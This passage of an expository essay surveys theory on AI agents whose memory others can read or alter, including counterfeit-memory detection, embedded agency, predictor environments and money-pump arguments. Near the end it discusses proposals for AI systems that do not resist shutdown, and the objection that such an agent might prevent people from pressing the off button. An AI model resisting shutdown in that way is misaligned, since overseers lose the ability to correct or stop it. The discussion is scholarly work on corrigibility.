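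The proof assumes unlimited storage, tools that never fail, and transformers built by hand to follow the chosen machine's rules perfectly. Real models make mistakes. If each cycle is correct with probability 0.999, all 1,000 cycles in a run are correct only 37% of the time.

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. A single model had to answer in one reply, with written reasoning allowed. The agent worked through the expression one operation at a time and saved each simpler version, so that $2 + 2 \times (5 - 1) + 3$ became $2 + 2 \times 4 + 3$. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. Across all lengths, GLM4.5-air made 341 mathematical errors as a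 single model and 126 as an agent, but replies that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

The saved expression contains only what one could work out from the original, so this memory only holds work in progress. The agent also called the model many times, while the single model replied once, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with equal computation.

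## What changes when others can read or alter the agent's memory?

A history-based policy takes the agent's actual history as input. A running program can use only what its memory holds of that history, and the memory sits on disks and servers that other programs and people can reach. Suppose the mail agent sends the invoice for order 118 on Monday, and an administrator deletes its log on Tuesday. On Wednesday the customer asks again. The agent's history still contains the invoice, so the history-based policy does nothing. The real agent finds an empty log and sends a second invoice.

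No other function of the history would describe this agent either, because editing the log changed how the agent acts without changing the messages it had received or the actions it had taken. Alexander's theorem, which gives every agent with private memory an equivalent function of its history, doesn't apply here because the administrator can change this agent's memory.

### Spotting a false memory

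In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment write the agent's whole memory at every step. The agent acts on whatever history it finds there. They call this history true if it has one entry for every step so far and each new memory extends the one before it without changing it, and counterfeit otherwise.

Their first theorem is that an agent can prove that some histories are counterfeit. A deterministic agent that knows its own rule can work out what it would have done after each remembered observation and compare that with the action it remembers. If the mail agent's log shows two invoices for order 118, somebody must have changed the log, because the agent would not have sent the second invoice with the first on record.

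This check misses any change that would not have affected an action. An empty log passes, because it contains no actions to compare. The check is also much weaker for an agent that acts partly at random, since it might have taken almost any action in the log. Orseau and Ring leave that case open. They also assume that nobody changes the agent's code. If somebody did, the agent would be comparing its past actions with a rule it did not have when it took them.

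### Changes that leave no trace

Their second theorem is that an environment can keep altering such an agent's memory for as long as the agent runs, and the agent cannot tell. The proof constructs an environment that lets the memory grow by, say, ten accurate entries, then cuts off the last five, replaces the last remaining observation with a different one, and starts again. The agent chose its last remaining action before that observation arrived, so the action is still consistent with the altered memory. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory about 100 times, and the agent remembers about 500 steps.

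The environment also learns more about the agent than the agent can, because it sees how the agent responds to both versions of the observation, while the agent remembers only one. The testers who copied language models halfway through a game of Hangman had the same advantage.

An agent with a trustworthy clock could detect the missing entries by comparing the number of entries in its memory with the time. For agents with a clock, Orseau and Ring switch from theorems to three "statements" with informal arguments, because proofs would need more formalism. The statements concern idealised agents that have unlimited computing power and differ in their goals.

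An agent that tries to predict its observations can still have its memory altered infinitely often. In an environment that always shows 0, the agent's behaviour eventually settles into a pattern that an ordinary program can compute, and the same happens in one that always shows 1. A third environment can therefore compute both complete histories, including the agent's actions. It then writes the all-0 history into memory at one step and the all-1 history at the next. Each history passes the agent's checks because it has the right length and the right actions, even though the agent's whole remembered past changes at every step. The same argument applies to agents that maximise reward, because in some environments they stop exploring and become predictable.

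An agent that seeks knowledge seems harder to deceive. According to the third statement, an environment can alter the agent's memory only finitely many times without detection, because it would have to predict the agent's actions. If it could always do so, two environments that differed only after actions the agent never takes would look the same to the agent forever. That contradicts an earlier result that the agent eventually learns its environment. Orseau and Ring point out that this argument has a gap, since the environment might not need to predict anything if it could turn the real history into a false one by a mechanical change, such as swapping symbols. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't rule out every other change.

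Encryption can work only where the agent has some way to write to its own memory, and not every environment provides one.

### Where every deterministic agent earns nothing

The third theorem concerns an environment that keeps erasing the agent's memory. The agent remembers only its latest observation, and there are two possible observations: $o_0$, which carries a reward of 0, and $o_1$, which carries a reward of 1. The environment works as follows:

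1. After the agent's first action, the environment returns $o_0$.
2. It notes the agent's second action, $a_2$, and returns $o_0$ again.
3. From the third step on, it returns $o_0$ if the agent repeats $a_2$, and $o_1$ if the agent does anything else.

A deterministic agent always takes the same action given the same memory. At the second step its memory is $o_0$ and it takes $a_2$. At the third step its memory is again $o_0$, so it takes $a_2$ again, receives $o_0$, and is back where it started. By induction it earns 0 at every step.

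In Orseau and Ring's environment, an agent that picks uniformly among its actions gets an average reward of $1 - 1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, because it receives a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from $a_2$. Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/|A|$, which is correct only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the agent averages 0.9 per step, not 0.1. The theorem holds either way, because both figures are above 0.

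Randomness helps here for the same reason it helps a memoryless policy in some POMDPs, which is that the agent can't tell one step from another. If it had a single counter that the environment could not erase, a deterministic agent could take one action at the second step and a different one at every later step, and earn 1 each time. The coin flip also has to be truly random. Most programs compute "random" numbers from a stored seed, and if the environment resets the seed along with everything else, the program draws the same number again and earns nothing.

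Orseau and Ring conclude that acting at random is necessary in certain universes, "perhaps our own". The theorem proves that such environments exist but gives no reason to think they are common.

### Reasoning from a memory that may be false

An agent that knows others can alter its memory has to ask how it came to have this one. It can't rely on knowing the time or its own past actions. For an agent that only watches, Orseau and Ring propose giving a memory $m$ the probability

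$$P(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t,$$

where $w_q$ is the prior probability of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory that $q$ writes at step $t$, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1.

Suppose the mail agent finds its log empty. It starts with probability 0.99 that nothing tampers with the log and 0.01 that something clears it at every step. Let the first step have weight 0.01 and each later step 99% of the weight of the one before, so that the weights sum to 1. Without tampering, the log is empty only at the first step, which contributes $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. With clearing, it is empty at every step, which contributes $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. The agent should therefore put the probability that something keeps clearing its log at about 50%, up from 1%.

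That conclusion depends heavily on the weights. If the first step has weight 0.1 and each later step has 90% of the previous step's weight, the probability that something clears the log falls to about 9%. The weights have to be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many steps can't add up to 1. The formula also counts every moment when the log is empty, much as the absent-minded driver may count every exit he meets.

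The problem is harder when the agent has to act. To choose well, it must predict what it will do next, but its later self won't know what came before and will have to reason about the present choice. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by averaging over all possible sequences of past actions, treating each as equally likely. They acknowledge that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

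### Protecting a real agent's record

Several people and programs can usually write to at least some of the places where a real agent keeps its state. Records change when staff correct them, software malfunctions, or someone restores a backup, and sometimes because an intruder wants the agent to behave differently.

The theory suggests that an agent can't tell from its memory alone whether someone has altered it. The agent needs to compare the memory with a record that whoever changes the memory can't also change. If another machine keeps a count of the log's entries, the mail agent can detect a deletion but not a replaced entry. If that machine keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole log, the agent can detect both. Neither helps if the same administrator controls both machines. An intact log shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the agent wrote them. If a customer lied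 in a message, the lie is still in the log, so the mail agent should also check with the accounts system before it does anything costly.

### Reading a private note

Reading an agent's memory can matter even if nobody changes it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments whose responses depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. One of their examples is an old puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the agent has to choose a city. It gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. Death knows the agent's policy and picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability $p$, it expects

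$$20p(1-p),$$

which is at most 5, at $p = 1/2$. Either deterministic policy earns 0.

Suppose two agents both choose by tossing a fair coin, but one tosses it at the moment of leaving and the other tosses it the night before and writes the result in a note. As long as the note stays private, the agents are behaviourally equivalent, and both have an expected payoff of 5. If Death can read the note, the agent that wrote it always meets Death and earns 0, while the other's expected payoff is still 5.

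Alexander's proof needs the note to be private when it sums over everything the agent might have written. With one note $m$, one action $a$ and one response $o$ from the environment, the sum is

$$\sum_m \pi(a, m)\,\mu(o \mid a, m).$$

Here $\mu$ doesn't factor out, because Death goes to whichever city is written in the note, Damascus or Aleppo. The agent's part of the probability can't be separated from the environment's part, so the proof can't continue past this step.

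### Running a copy of the agent

An environment that has a copy of the agent's program can simulate what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2022) calls this an extended environment. Its output depends on the agent $\pi$ as well as the history.

In the simplest case, there are two actions, $a$ and $b$, and one observation, $o$. Before the agent acts, the environment runs a copy of it on an invented history in which the agent saw $o$, did $b$, and saw $o$ again. The environment gives the real agent a reward at the start, which is 1 if the copy would do $a$ next and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0.

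One agent always does $a$. Another does $a$ except after that invented history, when it does $b$. Neither agent ever starts with $b$, so neither can reach the invented history through its own actions. The two behave identically in every ordinary environment, but in this one the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.

In an extended environment, the induction in Alexander's proof fails at the first observation because the factor $\mu(o \mid h)$, which was the same for both agents, becomes $\mu(o \mid \pi, h)$. For the opening reward of 1, this factor is 1 for one agent and 0 for the other. The arbitrary action that the equivalent agent takes after impossible histories also starts to matter, because a simulation can reveal it when ordinary environments never do.

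A firm could do something similar when choosing between two mail agents. Suppose it gives a copy of each agent a made-up log showing that the same invoice was sent to a customer twice. One agent apologises to the customer, and the other sends the invoice a third time. Neither agent would send a duplicate if its log were accurate, so their ordinary records would not have shown this difference.

In another of their environments, the right behaviour looks wrong. Each round has a button with probability 25%. If there is one, the agent earns 1 for pressing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were a button, and punishes the real agent if the copy presses it.

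| Policy | Reward with a button (25%) | Reward without one (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Never press | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. Pressing a visible button always gives an immediate reward, and nothing in the history links that habit to the losses in other rounds.

Alexander and colleagues also tried adding what they call a reality check to the agent. The agent compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken, which is also Orseau and Ring's test for counterfeit memories. If they don't match, the agent freezes, repeating one fixed action. In ordinary environments the actions always match, so the check makes no difference there.

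The check did help in an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The copy of the agent soon receives a history that the agent could not have produced, so it freezes and repeats one action. The real agent then only has to learn which action that is. When the researchers combined this environment with a pole-balancing game, two standard learning programs did significantly better with the check than without it. They conjecture that the check helps more generally, but a designer could build an environment that punishes agents for freezing.

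Copies of real agents can also interfere with the originals. Alexander and colleagues warn that a simulation may be wrong if all copies of an agent read and write the same file. If a tester runs a copy of the mail agent that shares its list of invoices, the copy may record order 118 as sent, and the real agent will then ignore the customer's request.

### Learning against a predictor

Newcomb's problem, published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, shows how an environment of this kind can mislead a learning program. In the version by Bell and colleagues, a clear box contains 5 and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent can take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor knows the agent's policy, and if the agent takes only the closed box with probability $p$, the predictor puts 10 in that box with probability $p$.

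Taking the closed box alone therefore earns $10p$ on average, and taking both earns $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole earns

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is greatest when the agent always takes only the closed box. But at any given $p$, taking both looks better by 5. A Q-learning program compares actions in just this way, so it drifts towards taking both boxes and ends up with 5 instead of 10.

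Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a program learns values for actions, estimates them accurately in the long run and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a policy whose actions all look best given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is the worst one. Death in Damascus also has only one, which is to choose each city half the time, and it is the best policy. But a program that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can never settle on an even split. Bellman's equation also fails in these environments, and some have no deterministic optimal policy.

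The effect can occur even when others predict the agent imperfectly. For example, when other drivers learn that a type of driverless car is cautious, they cut in front of it more often, so the value of driving cautiously depends on how consistently the car does it. Bell and colleagues leave agents with imperfect memory to future work.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that chooses correctly in Newcomb's problem (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent can keep several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best worst-case result. It handles only problems with a single state, so it doesn't yet show how such an agent should manage a memory.

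### Putting the agent inside its environment

All these difficulties come from treating the agent as something outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the standard picture of an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. It calls such agents "dualistic" and counts AIXI among them. A real agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no guaranteed boundary between itself and everything else.

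"Embedded Agency" is an informal survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment, and one obstacle shows why the mathematics is hard. Suppose an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the \$5. To calculate the expected value of taking the \$10, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the \$10, which is zero, so it can't compare the two options. Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't ensure a sensible answer. If the agent believes it would take the \$10 only after a hardware fault, it may expect taking the \$10 to go badly.

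Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, offer an equation instead. They move the agent into the world in two stages. First, the environment can rewrite the agent's memory and code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides what the next program actually is. Then the environment also does the agent's computing. The value of an agent becomes

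$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is everything in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, $\rho$ gives the probability of what comes next, $u$ measures how desirable the sequence is, and $\gamma_t$ weights each step. The formula no longer has separate terms for actions, observations and memory. For the mail agent, $\pi_1$ is the program and its empty log, and $\pi_2$ is whatever the disk holds one step later, including anything an administrator has changed. The designer chooses only $\pi_1$, which cannot exceed a fixed length.

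This model can describe an agent that somebody upgrades, damages or destroys. It also accounts for the time the agent spends thinking, which the theory of AIXI ignores. A real machine that tried to follow AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act. However, all the difficulty now lies in $\rho$, which has to describe the universe, and Orseau and Ring say that we greatly lack insight into it. If $\rho$ is the universal prior used in AIXI, no program can compute these values exactly. No agent can be best in every environment, even in the long run, because once environments can read the agent's code, for any agent there is one that gives it no reward and gives all other agents a reward of 1 per step.

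The model in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) is closer to programs that can run. Each agent has a "brain", a set of sensors and a set of actions. At each step the brain returns an action and a new brain, as a state machine would. The environment then computes the next state and the next list of agents, so it can change any part of an agent, remove agents or add new ones.

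Miles tested this in a grid where the agent walks to a goal. One square holds "whisky", which makes the agent act mostly at random until it drinks the "java" on another square. A Q-learning program learned to drink the java and then avoid the whisky. Miles then added "soap", which erases the program's table of learned values. The program never learned to avoid the soap, because the soap also erased what the program had learned about it.

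A second program made a copy of itself, let the copy try each change first, and accepted the change only if the copy earned more. It learned to avoid the soap, but it needed to know in advance which squares would change it. In one run it drank the whisky because its copy had earned more by luck. The method would have failed if the soap had also changed the original's memory.

The definition is too permissive. Miles gives the example of two agents, each with a sensor that reports what the other's sensor reports, so that neither reading has a definite value. The model also allows environments that no computer could run. Miles leaves for later work the problem of excluding these cases while still allowing agents that reason about each other.

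### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment with a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations. The agent has a prior over many universes and updates it after every observation and action, so its own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

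This matters most when other agents resemble it. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $q$, whichever choice that is, expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from refusing. It should cooperate if $q$ is above $5/7$. An agent that treats its choice as unrelated to the other's will always refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of the other agent's, and Meulemans and colleagues side with those who say it is.

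If the agent gives every possible history some probability, including those in which it acts out of character, it avoids dividing by zero. The agent's set of possible universes should also include the real one, which contains the agent itself, and this is harder to achieve. Earlier versions of AIXI had trouble meeting this requirement. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but keeps that prediction separate from its model of the environment. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed in 2025, uses a single model for both, but its own behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses, and it fails to learn from some sequences.

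Meulemans and colleagues meet the requirement in two ways. One uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The other uses a predictor they designed, whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor, and they prove that it exists. Some reflective oracles are computable "in the limit", meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually become right but can't always determine when they have. No one could run such an agent as defined. Meulemans and colleagues offer it as an ideal against which to compare practical systems, such as language models that predict both actions and observations.

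Their agents can reason about copies of themselves, but they still choose each action based on the complete and accurate history. The model has no separate memory for anyone to change, so it can't represent the mail agent that finds its log empty on Wednesday.

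## Do arguments for utility maximisation assume an agent without memory?

Most of the agents described so far try to maximise an expected total of rewards. Expected utility theory extends this to every rational agent, whatever it wants. It holds that a function $u$ gives each possible outcome a number, and that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of $u$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options as better, worse or equally good. Transitivity requires that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it also likes X at least as much as Z. The other two, independence and continuity, concern gambles.

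The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that a trader could use a series of swaps, called a money pump, to leave any agent that violates them worse off by its own preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and a similar argument to defend continuity.

### How a money pump works

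The first example dates from 1955. A candidate for a university job holds contract A, a full professorship at \$5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at \$5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the first in each pair has a higher rank for only slightly less money, but prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The candidate pays the dean \$20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and \$60 less.

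This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, and losing money to a trader who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know every offer in advance. The dean can still make money by rearranging the offers:

1. Pay \$20 to keep A, and the meeting ends.
2. Otherwise, swap A for B, and the meeting ends.
3. Otherwise, swap A for C or keep A.

At the last step, the candidate would take C. Declining at the second step therefore leads to C, so the candidate, who prefers B to C, would take B. Declining at the first step therefore leads to B, so the candidate pays \$20 if they prefer A to B even after paying. Declining every offer would have left the candidate with A without paying.

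The candidate pays at the first offer, before it has anything to remember. Memory helps only if it changes what the candidate would do at the last step.

### A gap in the agent's preferences

Memory matters in a different way when preferences are incomplete. Suppose the mail agent may also swap the firm's booking for a trade fair. Option A is a stand in Lyon, A+ is the same stand with free parking, and B is a stand in Turin. The agent prefers A+ to A, but it doesn't rank B against either because nobody has told it how to compare the two cities. This is different from finding A and B equally good, because then the free parking would make it prefer A+ to B.

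The agent starts with A+. An organiser offers to swap it for Turin, and then to swap Turin for Lyon without parking (A). The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A, which it considers worse than A+. An agent that looks only at its present booking and the present offer can make this mistake, but it can't if it remembers what it has given up and refuses anything worse.

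The second agent needs memory, even if its observation includes its current booking. When someone offers it A in exchange for B, it refuses if it once had A+ but may accept if it started with B. It needs one bit of memory to tell these cases apart. A memoryless agent can also stay safe by refusing every swap unless it prefers the new option. But if it starts with A, it will refuse to switch to Turin and miss a later chance to swap Turin for A+.

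### Decision-tree separability

Gustafsson's arguments depend on a premise, decision-tree separability, that rules out this use of memory. A decision tree shows every choice the agent may face and where each one leads. Write $T$ for the whole tree, $n$ for the agent's present position in it, $T_n$ for the part it can still reach, and $C(T,n)$ for the choices that are rational at $n$. The premise is

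$$C(T,n) = C(T_n,n).$$

Options the agent can no longer reach make no difference to what it may rationally choose. If an agent that starts with Turin may rationally take A, then an agent that gave up A+ for Turin may also rationally take A.

Separability resembles the result that an agent in an MDP can choose optimally from the current state alone, where the rest of the decision tree corresponds to the state. The MDP result follows from assumptions about rewards and transitions. Separability is an assumption about rationality, so it needs its own defence.

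Gustafsson grants that an agent can escape the swap from A+ to B to A by refusing the first offer. In fact it should refuse, because accepting could lead to something worse than A+ and to nothing better. But a more elaborate series of offers catches even this cautious agent. Let A− be A with a small fee, A−− be A with two small fees, and B− be B with a small fee. The agent doesn't rank any version of A against any version of B. It starts with A and knows what is coming:

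1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B−, or keep A.

At step 4, separability allows either choice. Going on at step 3 could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, but not to anything better than B, so the cautious agent would take B. At step 2, it might take A−− or go on to B. Going on at step 1 could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, but not to anything better than A−, so the agent takes A− at step 1 and pays a fee for something it could have kept for free.

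An agent that refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down doesn't pay. If it turned down A− at step 1, it would refuse A−− at step 2. If it turned down B at step 3, it would refuse B− at step 4 and keep A. Going on at step 1 can therefore lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better. The agent has no earlier choices to remember at step 1, but it avoids paying there because it can rely on remembering its choices later.

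The same rule would also protect the job candidate, who would refuse C at the last step after turning down B. But the candidate prefers C to A, so refusing C would mean acting against that preference. The mail agent never has to do this, because it uses the rule only to choose between options it doesn't rank.

Separability only rules out treating a lost option as a reason for a choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, slightly overstates this by taking separability to mean that "agents have no memory". Gustafsson's agents know the whole decision tree and their place in it, and they may treat the past as evidence about what will happen next. An agent that satisfies separability could remember everything and still choose as if it had just been switched on and given the remaining offers. The absent-minded driver, by contrast, would use the past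 if he could recall it.

### Should a lost option matter?

In the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond based his defence of expected utility on an even stronger principle, that choices should be judged by their consequences alone. Gustafsson defends separability on similar grounds, arguing that once the agent has given up A+, the loss is a sunk cost. At the second offer the agent chooses between two stands that it doesn't rank, so it has no reason to regret that choice, and any regret should be about the first swap.

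Another economist, Mark Machina, gave a well-known counterexample in 1989. A mother has one treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. The mother can still give the treat to either child or toss again, just as before. If only her remaining options mattered, she should toss again for the same reason as the first time, and she would never hand over the treat. It seems more reasonable for her to remember that Abigail won and give her the treat.

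Gustafsson replies that the mother's options have changed. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the fair outcome is now available without another toss. Described this way, the example is compatible with separability. The reply is convincing, but the mother still has to remember the toss to know which outcome she is bringing about.

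The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, a more general way for an agent's past to affect its choices. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and carries it out. In some versions it does so even when it later prefers something else, and in others it comes to care about keeping to the plan. In a milder version, it follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate. This version wouldn't help the job candidate, but it would stop the mail agent from taking B− at step 4 if its plan was to keep A.

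Gustafsson objects that having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it once the original reasons for the plan are gone. The mail agent ruled out B− at the start only because B was available and better. By step 4, B is no longer available, so taking B− isn't irrational.

This objection shows at most that the agent may take B−, not that it will. A designer could build an agent that never does. The difference matters because, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out, writers outside AI safety usually conclude from money pumps that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom, whereas those in AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it. If an agent reliably remembers what it turned down and acts on that memory, nobody can pump it this way, whether or not philosophers consider its rule a requirement of rationality.

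Some critics reject separability outright. *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that all of Gustafsson's arguments assume separability, which "updateless" agents violate. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any information, even when a different action now looks better. This can lead to better outcomes in problems like Newcomb's, where a predictor responds to the agent's whole policy.

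### When hidden state shapes preferences

The mail agent uses its memory to cope with a gap in its preferences. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that internal state can also cause such gaps. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities can describe this, since it would have to rank each city above the other. Splitting New York into two states, "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia", fixes this problem. But the traveller can't go directly from one to the other and so never chooses between them, which leaves the preferences over the new states incomplete.

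Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Suppose Ann holds only wheat and Bob only copper. If Ann has \$80 and Bob has \$20, the market holds \$80 of wheat and \$20 of copper. If Bob gains \$60 at Ann's expense and prices then return to where they started, the market holds \$20 of wheat and \$80 of copper. The market's holdings at given prices depend on its history, so no single utility function over its total holdings describes it.

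Wentworth models such systems as committees. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a swap only if no member loses by it. Two members can represent the mail agent's preferences. One ranks the options A+, A, B from best to worst, and the other ranks them B, A+, A. Both prefer A+ to A, but one vetoes any swap that involves Turin. This committee can't be money-pumped, and it needs no memory beyond its present booking.

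*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* includes the reply that we should expect a market to have preferences over who holds what, not over totals. On this view, a market can sensibly distinguish Ann gaining \$60 from Bob gaining \$60, and the state seems hidden only to someone who looks at the totals.

Wentworth later changed his mind and argued that the committee can be wasteful. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), two friends, John and David, share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John likes anchovy less than either and David likes it more than either, so one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and another topping. Suppose that over many evenings they get ten chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and twenty chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If John stops vetoing the first swap and David allows a random half of the second, they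 end up with ten fewer mushroom pizzas, ten more pepperoni and as many anchovy as before, which both of them prefer.

The friends therefore have a reason to agree in advance to act more like a single agent with complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make such commitments. They call the argument informal and list its weak points. For example, the friends think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they consider each pizza, and the agreement may fail if they disagree about which offers to expect.

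### Planning without a complete ranking

The gain in the pizza example is the one the cautious memoryless agent missed by refusing to go from A to B and then to A+. An agent that plans can make this gain without ranking Lyon against Turin. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule for doing so, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent first sets aside any plan that is worse than another plan still available, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has set aside. It then drops any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier step. It may follow any plan that is left.

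Under this rule, a mail agent that gave up A+ for Turin may stay with Turin but must not take A. If it starts with A and knows that it can reach A+ through Turin, it must not stay with A, but it may stop at Turin or go on to A+.

Petersen proves that an agent that knows the tree and follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. Similar results hold when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. The proofs require the agent's preferences to have no cycles like the job candidate's. Because the rule uses the past only to decide between options that the agent doesn't rank, the agent never has to act against a preference. The rule violates separability, and it depends on a reliable record. If someone between the two offers deleted the mail agent's note about A+, the agent could still end up with A.

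Petersen developed the rule to support the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being switched off. An agent with complete preferences would prefer some shutdown times to others, which could give it a reason to press the off button or to stop people from pressing it. Thornley's agent has no preference between courses of events that differ in when it is shut down. This is meant to make it not care about shifting probability from one shutdown time to another. Other rules in the proposal determine what it does.

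In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that once the agent has picked a plan, it will act as if its preferences were complete. If it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may prevent people from pressing it. Petersen replies that an agent which picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if given the same choice again, so its choice of B doesn't reveal a preference for B. But Petersen agrees that gaps in an agent's preferences don't alone make it willing to shut down, and that Thornley's other rules have to ensure this.

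Petersen also proves limits on how far repeated choices can narrow what the agent will accept. If the agent meets no unforeseen outcomes, its choice among the acceptable ones stays as open as before. Suppose instead that new outcomes do turn up, and that all the outcomes fall into groups where the agent ranks any two in the same group but none across groups. Then at least one outcome in each group stays open. With a thousand possible stands in Lyon and a thousand in Turin, this guarantees that at least two stay open, one in each city.

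The disagreement is partly about whether to consider one run of the agent or several. In one run, the mail agent gives up the improved Lyon option (A+) for Turin (B) and then refuses the ordinary Lyon option (A), as if it preferred Turin. In another, it gives up Turin with parking for Lyon and then refuses Turin without parking, as if it preferred Lyon. No fixed ranking of A and B describes both runs, so the gap is real. But people who want to switch off a running system face a single run, where Wentworth's worry applies unless further rules prevent it.

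### What does the utility function depend on?

The argument about markets depended on whether the utility function took total or individual holdings as its input. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* lists four basic kinds of input: states of the environment, observations, internal states and actions. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about the state of the environment. One that wants a perfect virtual reality cares about its observations. An agent that cares only about being happy values an internal state, and "twitch-bot", which cares only about twitching, values an action.

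Suppose the mail agent remembers what it gave up, accepts Turin in exchange for A+, and accepts A in exchange for Turin when it started with Turin. If it were maximising a utility function over its final booking, we would need

$$u(B) \ge u(A^+) > u(A) \ge u(B),$$

which is impossible. A utility function over observations fails in the same way if the agent observes only its present booking. With a utility function over the actions "accept" and "refuse", the agent would always accept, always refuse or not care.

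Internal state removes the problem. Let $i$ be the agent's internal state, including the current offer and its note about A+, and let $\pi(i)$ be the action it takes. Define

$$U(i,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent now maximises a utility function, but so does every other agent with a deterministic rule, including the job candidate who keeps paying the dean. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses the same construction, which works equally well with the history in place of $i$.

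*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) uses this freedom to argue against the claim that any AI nobody can exploit must be a dangerous maximiser. For example, a trading program could copy a profit-maximiser whenever the profit-maximiser would act legally, and otherwise make no trades. This program would also maximise a utility function, one that depends on its actions. A utility function over whole histories can even include rules that require memory, such as never being the first to betray a partner. Whether an AI will seek power then depends on what it cares about, which the theorem doesn't specify.

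A detailed enough description of outcomes also makes money pumps impossible. Suppose "Lyon without parking, after giving up parking" counts as a different outcome from "Lyon without parking, having never had it". The organiser can't offer the second to an agent that has already given up parking, so no series of offers can expose an inconsistency. Similarly, using the whole history as the state of an MDP guarantees the Markov property in any environment.

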